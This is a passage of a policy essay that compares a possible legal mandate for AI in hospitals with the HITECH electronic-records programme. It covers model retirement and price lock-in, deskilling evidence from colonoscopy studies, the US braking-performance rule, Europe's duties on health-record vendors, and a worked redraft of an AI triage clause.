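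Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models but considerably changed the estimated distances between them. A regulator could therefore use a public benchmark to decide which of two models is better and still be wrong about whether either is good enough, which is what certification usually has to establish.

### From counting to extra work

HITECH created extra work by measuring things that the software could count only if a doctor entered them. An AI system can record its own use, so a law that counted scans read or notes drafted would add no typing. Doctors would have extra work again if the law required proof that a person had reviewed each result. A doctor who had to confirm 60 results a day, at ten seconds each, would lose ten minutes, and the clicks would not prove careful reading, just as the old boxes marked "reviewed" did not. If Poon and colleagues are right that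 staff have less room for new work now, even a small burden would do more harm than it did in 2011.

A measure of AI use can be a poor one even if software counts it automatically. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) distinguishes between an organisation's decision to buy AI, a worker's decision to consult it, and reliance, which is how often the worker replaces their own judgement with the AI's. Purchases and log-ins are easy to count, but what happens to the patient depends on reliance. More reliance isn't always better, since people sometimes reject good advice from AI and sometimes accept bad advice. A law that rewarded doctors for accepting recommendations would reward them even when the recommendations were wrong.

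### Models that change or disappear

A hospital that bought a certified EHR in 2011 could expect the product to receive updates and still exist ten years later. Zhang and colleagues found that AI developers typically announce the retirement of a model version after 11 months and stop serving it after 16. A law that required a particular version for two years would typically outlast it by eight months. South Korea took 18 months to develop, review and introduce its AI textbooks, which was too little time for schools but longer than a model version typically lasts.

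Customers can avoid this problem if the developer lets them download the model and run their own copy. A law could also name a product and let the vendor replace the model inside it. The product would then stay available, but the test results that justified the law might come from a model no longer in use.

Governments can also interrupt supply. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, 2026 to force Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the order as a ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the decision was arbitrary because the government had no agreed threshold for when a model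 was too dangerous. It also criticised the government for acting after customers had started using the model. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review questioned whether export law covered the models.

Customers had little chance to prepare for the order. If another law had required a hospital to use one of those models, the hospital would have had to stop the work or break the law for 19 days. Many customers could have used a substitute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. But a substitute is useful only if the customer has already tested it and the law allows it.

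### One error in many places

If a law required every hospital to use the same model, a patient could meet the same mistake wherever they went. Researchers call this dependence on one system algorithmic monoculture. Suppose a model misses 10% of a certain kind of tumour. If a second hospital uses a different model that also misses 10%, and the two make unrelated mistakes, both will miss only 1% of the tumours. If the second hospital uses the same model on the same scan, both will miss close to 10%, so the second opinion is almost worthless. Different models often learn from similar data and share some errors, so the benefit of using different models is smaller than in this example.

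The average accuracy at each hospital is the same in both cases, so certification tests of individual products would not reveal the problem. EHRs carried some of this risk, but hospitals set up their drug warnings so differently that even those using the same software missed different dangers. The risk from AI is greatest where every customer uses the same version with the same settings.

One advantage of using a single model is that its developer can correct a mistake for everyone at once. But someone has to notice the mistake first, which is harder when no hospital uses anything else for comparison. The OpenRouter figures show that customers can concentrate on a few models without any law, so a requirement would worsen the problem but not be its only cause.

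### Losing the skill to work without AI

Doctors who work with AI every day may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Four Polish clinics had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The study compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 after.

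A fall of six percentage points would matter to patients, because doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancers. But the researchers did not assign examinations at random. Doctors may have begun using the AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, which would lower the rate among the remaining patients even if no doctor had lost skill. The study periods were also short, so seasonal changes could have contributed to the fall.

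A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). In the trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
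| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. The experienced doctors had not done better with the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate loss. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

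AI might help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, although the study covered only six doctors and used past records.

The evidence on lost skill is therefore mixed, and nearly all the evidence cited here concerns one procedure. A legal requirement would still make any loss more serious. Clinics that choose to use AI can keep doing some examinations without it, as the Polish ones did, which gives doctors practice and lets researchers see whether their skills are declining. If the law required AI in every examination, any decline might go unnoticed until the AI was unavailable.

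### What it costs to freeze a choice

A law that fixes which model people use can also lock in the price they pay, while equally good work gets cheaper elsewhere. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. They found that this cost fell about 13-fold a year. In one case, the cost of answering a PhD-level science question with 75% accuracy fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

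If a buyer pays the going rate on the first day and the rule lasts two years, then

**price paid ÷ going rate at the end = 13 × 13 = 169**

This figure holds only if the price keeps falling at the same pace, the rule fixes the price as well as the model, and the benchmark represents the buyer's own work. It also requires that, without the rule, the buyer would switch at no cost to the cheapest adequate model whenever one appeared, which few hospitals would do.

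The buyer pays 169 times the going rate only on the last day of the two years. If the price falls smoothly, the total bill over that period is about five times what the buyer would have paid at the going rate. The next table shows the same calculation with other estimates.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Overpayment on the last day | Total bill compared with the going rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
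| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 169 times | 5.2 times |
| Roodman and Bye, for a score AI first reached two years ago | 4.7-fold | 22 times | 3.2 times |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3.4-fold (71%) | 12 times | 2.7 times |
| Zhu | 1.7-fold (40%) | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Roodman and Bye follow only the cheapest model that reaches each score, while Zhang et al. and Zhu estimate how prices change across all models on sale, adjusting for quality. A buyer who constantly shops around would lose an amount closer to Roodman and Bye's figure, and an ordinary buyer would lose an amount closer to the other two. Zhu's estimate is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 5.9 times on the last day. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen at all, partly because the data covered few models.

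Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the pace slows steadily between those points, the cost falls about 350-fold over the two years. Legislators who want to give schools or hospitals the most advanced model available would therefore lock in its price when it is falling fastest.

Waiting for the required model to get cheaper would not help much. Zhang and colleagues found that developers rarely change the price of an existing version, and that the price of a given level of quality fell almost entirely because new versions arrived. Two developers raised the prices of heavily used versions after low introductory offers. A fixed price would protect buyers from such an increase, but so would a price ceiling, which would not require anyone to keep the model.

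The model is also only part of what a hospital buys. Suppose a hospital pays $1 million a year for an AI system, with $200,000 going to use of the model and the rest to connections, support and training. If the model became 169 times cheaper, the same system would cost about $801,000, so a hospital still paying $1 million would be overpaying by 25%. The larger loss could be in quality, because the same $200,000 could have bought a much better model.

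### When AI is easier to replace

General models are easier to replace than EHRs because many of them accept the same kind of request and return the same kind of answer. A hospital keeps this advantage only if the rest of its system doesn't depend on one model's peculiarities. To replace the model in a scribe, the hospital might have doctors check the new one on 500 recorded consultations, which would cost about $12,500 at ten minutes each and $150 an hour. A sepsis alert is harder to replace because the hospital has to choose a new threshold for its own patients, wait for enough cases to test it, and teach nurses how to respond.

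Fitting AI into existing work has long been a problem. The National Academy of Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2022) lists difficulty connecting tools to EHRs, poorly understood user needs and unclear clinical processes among the main obstacles. Better models do not remove these obstacles, and each obstacle a hospital overcomes for one product gives it another reason to keep that product.

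AI could also make it cheaper to leave an EHR by helping to convert old records, although staff would still have to check the results. In the earlier example, switching costs the hospital $50 million, including $5 million to convert data and $4 million to rebuild connections. Even if AI halved both, switching would still cost $45.5 million, because the hospital would save nothing on licences, retraining or lost appointments.

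AI's clearest advantage over health records is that it is easier to test in trials. Researchers can switch an AI scribe on for some doctors and off for others and measure the time saved within two months, as they did in Los Angeles. No hospital could test an EHR that way. But effects on health take longer to measure. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025, more than twice the typical life of a language model version. A government can find out quickly whether AI saves time, but the model it tested may no longer be available by the time it learns whether patients live longer.

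### How much can one case prove?

American health care is an unusual place to test a technology requirement. The government pays for much of the care and regulates it closely, insurers demand detailed records, and a mistake can kill someone. A law requiring AI in courts or schools would meet different incentives. Yu and Talwalkar interviewed 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and public services about how professionals use AI. People in the other three fields often used AI to search and organise large collections of documents, but people in medicine did not necessarily do so. Lawyers avoided using it to tailor messages to different readers, though people in other fields did use it for that. The sample included only two people from law, so the study cannot show how common these habits are, but the differences are a reason not to assume that teachers or judges would respond as doctors did.

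The conclusion also depends on which technology is compared with AI, and critics of AI often choose EHRs because so many people dislike them. *The clinical artificial intelligence department* (Cosgriff, Stone and colleagues, 2020) begins by asking whether AI might replace the EHR as "the most disappointing application of technology within medicine". Requirements that work tend to attract less attention. For example, few people now discuss England's successful programme to digitise X-rays.

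Gulamali and colleagues compare AI with remote appointments, a more encouraging case. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of American doctors whose practices could offer remote appointments rose from 25.1% to 74.4%. Medicare had agreed to pay for more of these appointments, and the government had funded better internet access and centres that helped practices get started. The pandemic was probably the main reason for the increase, so this case is also weak evidence about the effects of policy. Still, starting with this comparison instead of HITECH would make a writer more optimistic about government support for AI.

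A fairer test would select technology requirements from many fields, without regard to how they turned out, and compare those with short deadlines, weak certification or a single supplier to the rest. Without that comparison, legislators can learn from HITECH how a requirement may go wrong, but not how often this happens.

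## How could a law requiring AI avoid the same failures?

A law requiring AI could avoid many of HITECH's failures if legislators specified a result instead of a tool, waited for evidence from ordinary use, and made vendors responsible for faults. These safeguards would also make the law slower to take effect and harder to enforce. For some uses of AI, legislators would do better to fund standards and training instead of requiring AI. David Brailer, the first head of ONC, preferred this kind of spending to HITECH's subsidies.

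### Would standards and training have been enough in 2009?

Robert Wachter asked Brailer in an interview for *The Digital Doctor* (2015) whether he would have turned down HITECH's $30 billion. Brailer said he would have taken the money but spent it on standards, interoperability, a "Geek Squad" to help with training and installation, and a cloud-based "medical Internet". He said he would never have paid direct subsidies to providers. A reader posted the exchange under Wachter's article on Epic.

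Brailer did not deny that the subsidies had spread the software. In Managed Care's *A Conversation With David J. Brailer, MD, PhD* (2013), he said that nearly every hospital had an electronic record system or was installing one, but that the other national goals were lagging. In Healthcare Innovation's *At the AMDIS HIMSS Symposium, David Brailer Offers a Critical View*, he recalled that the federal plan of 2004 had also called for interoperability and for records that patients could use.

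Without subsidies, adoption would probably have been much slower. Adler-Milstein and Jha estimate that the payments caused slightly more than half of the growth among eligible hospitals. Standards and training might have made up some of the difference, but most hospitals without an EHR said they lacked capital, and training would not have helped them pay for a $20 million system.

HITECH did fund some of what Brailer wanted. Its Regional Extension Centers gave practices hands-on help, and spending $30 billion on that help would have bought about 45 times as much of it. According to Reichard (2009), David Blumenthal, who took over ONC in 2009, thought the country needed federal funding, geek squads and performance-based payment together. But most of the money went to payments for adoption and use.

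Standards alone might not have made hospitals share data. John Halamka, who served on several of the committees that wrote them, told AHRQ PSNet (2018) that standards were "necessary but not sufficient". But standards are much easier to introduce before thousands of hospitals have bought incompatible products. England's X-ray programme had that advantage because scans already had a common file format.

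The best use of the money in 2009 was probably to fund standards first and then subsidize hospitals that could not raise the capital. Brailer's list suits AI better than it suited EHRs, because a hospital can try an AI scribe without spending $20 million. Lack of capital is therefore less of an obstacle, but connecting and checking the tool are still difficult.

### A performance standard for car brakes

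The American rule on automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a good example of a law that requires a result. AEB uses sensors to detect an imminent crash, then brakes if the driver has not, or brakes harder if the driver has not braked enough. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, issued the rule in May 2024, and it requires AEB on all new cars and light trucks.

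The rule is not a pure performance standard, since it requires a type of product. But it sets how well a car must perform on a test track and leaves the design to the carmaker. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, summarise the main requirements. A car must:

- avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph
- detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark
- brake automatically at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian.

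The car must also pass tests for unnecessary braking and warn the driver if the system malfunctions. The braking tests check whether the car hits anything, whereas EHR certification checked that a drug warning could appear on the screen.

NHTSA had much more evidence about automatic emergency braking (AEB) than Congress had about EHRs in 2009. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* describes research going back to the 1990s. In 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99% of the market promised to make low-speed AEB standard by September 2022, and about 90% of new vehicles made that year had some form of it. An insurers' research institute estimated that AEB cut front-to-rear crashes by 50%, and that the pedestrian version cut pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27%.

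The carmakers' promise covered only speeds up to 25 mph, and the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen at higher speeds. NHTSA estimated that its tougher standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. It expected most cars to need only better software, and about 5% to need a second radar sensor.

MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025), a larger study published after the rule, covers 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. Crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles fell by only 9%. The study recorded whether a car was built with AEB, not whether the system was switched on, so the figures may understate what it can do. Still,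 the evidence for AEB is much weaker for pedestrians than for cars.

The carmakers' trade association asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule in June 2024, and NHTSA made only small changes. The association's president, John Bozzella, called this "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety. The association sued in January 2025, and the court paused the case a month later while the new administration reviewed the rule.

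On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light in early tests. The agency also asked for evidence on cars that brake unexpectedly. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA finalizes the proposal.

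Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), from an alliance of safety groups and insurers, calls the delay unnecessary and says 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. That figure includes low-speed systems that fall far short of the new standard, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, if NHTSA's estimate is right, applying the standard two years later would mean up to about 720 more deaths, or fewer if many cars meet it early.

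One problem was that the strongest evidence was for systems less capable than the rule required. Existing AEB had prevented rear-end crashes in ordinary driving. For the higher speeds, NHTSA relied on track tests that many 2019 and 2020 models had passed, but this did not mean that every new car could pass every time. NHTSA had first proposed to require most of the standard after three years and the hardest pedestrian tests after four, then replaced this with a single five-year deadline. If it had kept separate deadlines, it could have delayed only the hardest tests.

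Few AI tools for hospitals have evidence as good as AEB had. Wachter describes a review of Epic's AI tools for clinical decisions in which none ranked patients correctly more than 79% of the time. But waiting for better evidence also means that some patients go without a good tool that would have helped them.

### Checking the product after people start using it

EHR certification missed faults that appeared only after hospitals had set up the software, so a law on AI should also require tests after installation. The Leapfrog test, which checks drug warnings in individual hospitals, is a working example. To test on a national scale, a regulator could follow the MITRE study, in which carmakers supplied data on the equipment in each car and researchers matched it with police crash reports. Hospitals could record which version of an AI tool they used for each patient, so that researchers could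 compare patient outcomes between versions. This would take staff time and create another large store of sensitive data.

A product can also report some of its own failures, as the braking rule requires. The software at the VA hospital in Spokane instead displayed lost orders as complete. Self-reporting has limits with AI, because a model can overlook a tumour without malfunctioning.

People often notice faults before tests reveal them, and the law should protect those who report them from the day the requirement begins. The American ban on contract clauses that stopped hospitals from discussing EHR faults took effect nine years after the first incentive payments. Wachter writes that people in health care who criticize Epic still often insist on anonymity. A law requiring AI would therefore need both a ban on such clauses and a confidential way to report faults to the regulator. Vendors would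 have to accept that competitors might see their screens, and regulators would have to sort through some mistaken reports.

### Europe's duties on record vendors

HITECH's penalties fell on hospitals and doctors, although vendors controlled how well the products exchanged data. The European Health Data Space, a European Union law on health records, puts much more of the duty on vendors. European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)* gives its timetable:

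- March 2025: the law enters into force.
- March 2027: deadline for several of the detailed technical rules.
- March 2029: countries begin exchanging patient summaries and electronic prescriptions.
- March 2031: they add scans, laboratory results and hospital discharge reports.
- March 2035: countries outside the EU can apply to join the network for research data.

The vendors' duties begin in the same two steps, in 2029 and 2031. According to the European Commission's *Certification of EHR systems*, each product must be able to import and export these records in a common European format and log who has looked at them. Vendors must test both functions before selling the product, and they must publish the results. They must also keep a register of complaints, warn users about faults, and correct, withdraw or recall products that break the rules.

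The law also addresses lock-in. Under the text Ringholm reproduces, the parts of an EHR that handle exchange and logging may not include features that unduly hinder a customer from exporting data to switch to another product. American rules, by contrast, let each vendor choose its own export format. Abulibdeh and colleagues see the European requirements as a way to prevent a monopoly like the one they believe Epic has.

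That may be too optimistic. In the earlier example, changing vendors would cost the hospital $50 million, and a common format could save at most the $9 million for data and connections. The European format also covers only certain kinds of records.

The tests are also narrow, covering data exchange and logging but not whether a doctor can easily choose the wrong dose. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes the scheme as a mandatory self-assessment, in which the vendor shows that its product complies. Automated tests should make cheating harder than a simple declaration would, but a vendor that fails can try again and has to publish only the successful result.

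Europe is also moving slowly. Redacción Médica's *Un paso más hacia la historia clínica única* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was still settling how countries will share clinical data. Hospitals will keep buying systems before the vendors' duties begin. Until 2029 there will be little evidence on whether the law works. The Commission's forecast that the law will save €11 billion over ten years deserves the same caution as RAND's forecast for EHRs.

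A similar law for AI could require vendors to hand over a hospital's corrections, settings and test results in a standard format. It could also require them to show, before a sale, that another product can use the exported data. These requirements would raise vendors' costs, and the fixed costs would be hardest on small companies, as they were with EHR certification. The government could reduce the burden by supplying free testing software, as the European Commission plans to do.

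### An expiry date and a way out

A requirement can stay in force after it stops being useful if nobody has to decide whether to keep it. Minnesota's EHR mandate remained law for more than four years after its 2015 deadline, although it had no penalty. If it had expired automatically, legislators would have had to justify renewing it. Medicare's ACCESS programme has a ten-year term, which may suit a programme that pays for results in chronic disease, such as lower blood pressure. A law that named an AI model would need to expire much sooner.

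An expiry date achieves little if users can't stop using the product. VA's contract with Oracle had an end date, but changing vendor halfway through the rollout would have left VA with three systems. If a product fails a test or its vendor withdraws it, a law on AI should therefore also give users the right to cancel the contract, help moving their data, and enough time to find a replacement without breaking the law.

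The eClinicalWorks and Evolv settlements gave customers some of these rights. Few of Evolv's school districts used their right to exit, which suggests that such a right alone won't make many customers leave. Patients or pupils lose whatever protection the product gave them during any grace period, so the period should be short where a safe substitute already exists.

### Redrafting a clause on AI triage

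Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need treatment. Suppose a legislature is considering this clause:

*From January 1, 2028, every hospital with an emergency department shall use a certified AI triage system.*

The table changes it one step at a time. The wording and numbers are illustrative.

| Change | New wording | What the legislature gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Require a result | Every hospital with an emergency department shall ensure that a doctor sees at least 95% of critically ill patients within ten minutes of arrival, by any means it chooses. | Easy enforcement. An inspector can see at once whether a hospital has the software, but has to read patients' records to check waiting times. |
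| Demand evidence first | The duty begins one year after a trial in at least 20 hospitals, five of them rural, shows that they can meet the target without harming other patients. | A fixed starting date. If the trial fails, the duty never begins. |
| Test after installation | A hospital that uses AI for triage shall test it on its own patients before relying on it, every six months, and whenever the vendor changes the model. | Fast updates, including some that would have helped patients. |
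| Make replacement possible | The vendor shall export the hospital's data and settings in a published format. The hospital shall work one shift a month without the system. | Some speed on those shifts, in return for staff who can still do triage themselves. |
| Put duties on the vendor | The vendor shall tell all customers and the regulator about a dangerous fault within two days, and shall correct or withdraw the product. | Some small vendors, which may not be able to afford this. |
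| Protect reports | No vendor or employer may penalise anyone for reporting a suspected fault in good faith. | Some of the vendor's secrecy about its design. |
| Add an expiry date and an exit | The duty ends after four years unless the legislature renews it. If a product fails or its vendor withdraws it, the hospital may cancel without charge and has six months to replace it. | Some certainty for investors, and up to six months of protection for patients. |

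After the first change, no hospital would have to use AI. A hospital might meet the target by hiring another nurse, and the later rules on AI would apply only to hospitals that chose to use it. That should satisfy legislators who mainly wanted to help patients, but not those who wanted to promote AI.

The target needs a careful definition because a hospital could improve its score by calling fewer patients critically ill. Independent reviewers would therefore have to check a sample of records and decide who had needed immediate care. They would also have to check how long other patients waited, because a hospital could meet the target by neglecting those who are slightly less ill.

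Small hospitals would find the six-monthly test difficult because they see few critically ill patients. A hospital with 10,000 emergency visits a year, 1% of them by critically ill patients, would see only 50 such patients in six months. If the AI recognised 45 of them, its measured success rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. Ten similar hospitals could combine their results and narrow the range to between 87% and 92%, but the combined figure might still hide one hospital that had set up the system badly.

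### Objections to these safeguards

Some results are too hard to measure for a performance standard to work. A school might need years to learn whether an AI tutor improved its pupils' education, and many other things would affect the pupils in the meantime. A poor measure can be worse than none, as with the "dead letter boxes" of meaningful use. In such cases, a legislature determined to act may do better to require a tool that trials support. A compromise is to use a test that stands in for the real result, as the braking rule does, but regulators would have to keep checking that products that pass the test actually prevent harm.

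Open criteria can slow adoption because each buyer has to compare several products, and a rural hospital may have nobody qualified to do that. A regulator could save buyers time by publishing comparable test results for every product, rather than writing the criteria around one company, as Kansas legislators did. Some delay would remain, and if the product works well, the delay will hurt people.

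Expiry dates can deter investment. Suppose a vendor must spend $12 million to build a product that would earn $3 million a year while the requirement lasts. If the law expires after three years, the vendor earns $9 million and loses $3 million overall. With an even chance of renewal for another three years, its expected earnings rise to $13.5 million, which makes the investment barely worthwhile. The vendor might charge more to cover the risk or decide not to build the product.

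But a law without an expiry date doesn't guarantee a market either, as South Korea's publishers discovered when parliament ended the official status of AI textbooks after one semester. A vendor can plan for a date it knows in advance. It is also less exposed if customers would want the product without the law, which is a good reason not to rely on a requirement for all the demand.

### The case for requiring nothing

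Consumer ratings, public testing and a voluntary agreement led carmakers to put some form of automatic emergency braking in about 90% of new vehicles before any federal rule required it. American hospitals are also buying AI without a legal requirement. Since AI products change so quickly, even a well-drafted requirement may direct money towards outdated ones. A government could instead fund trials, common data formats and help for small hospitals, much as Brailer proposed for EHRs. If a tool then proved worthwhile, most hospitals would have their own reasons to buy it.

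But voluntary adoption has limits. NHTSA found that only about 70% of vehicles had electronic stability control or rear-view technology while it relied on consumer ratings to promote them. Carmakers agreed to the easier, low-speed version of automatic emergency braking, which left out most fatal crashes. NHTSA also doubted that ratings would work as well for pedestrian braking, because it protects people outside the car.

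If an AI scribe saves a hospital money and spares its doctors an hour of typing, the hospital already has good reason to buy it, and a requirement would add little except paperwork. The case for a requirement is stronger when most of the benefit goes to people who have no say in the purchase, just as pedestrians have no say in which cars other people buy. Even then, a grant may be fairer than a penalty if the hospital can't afford the system.
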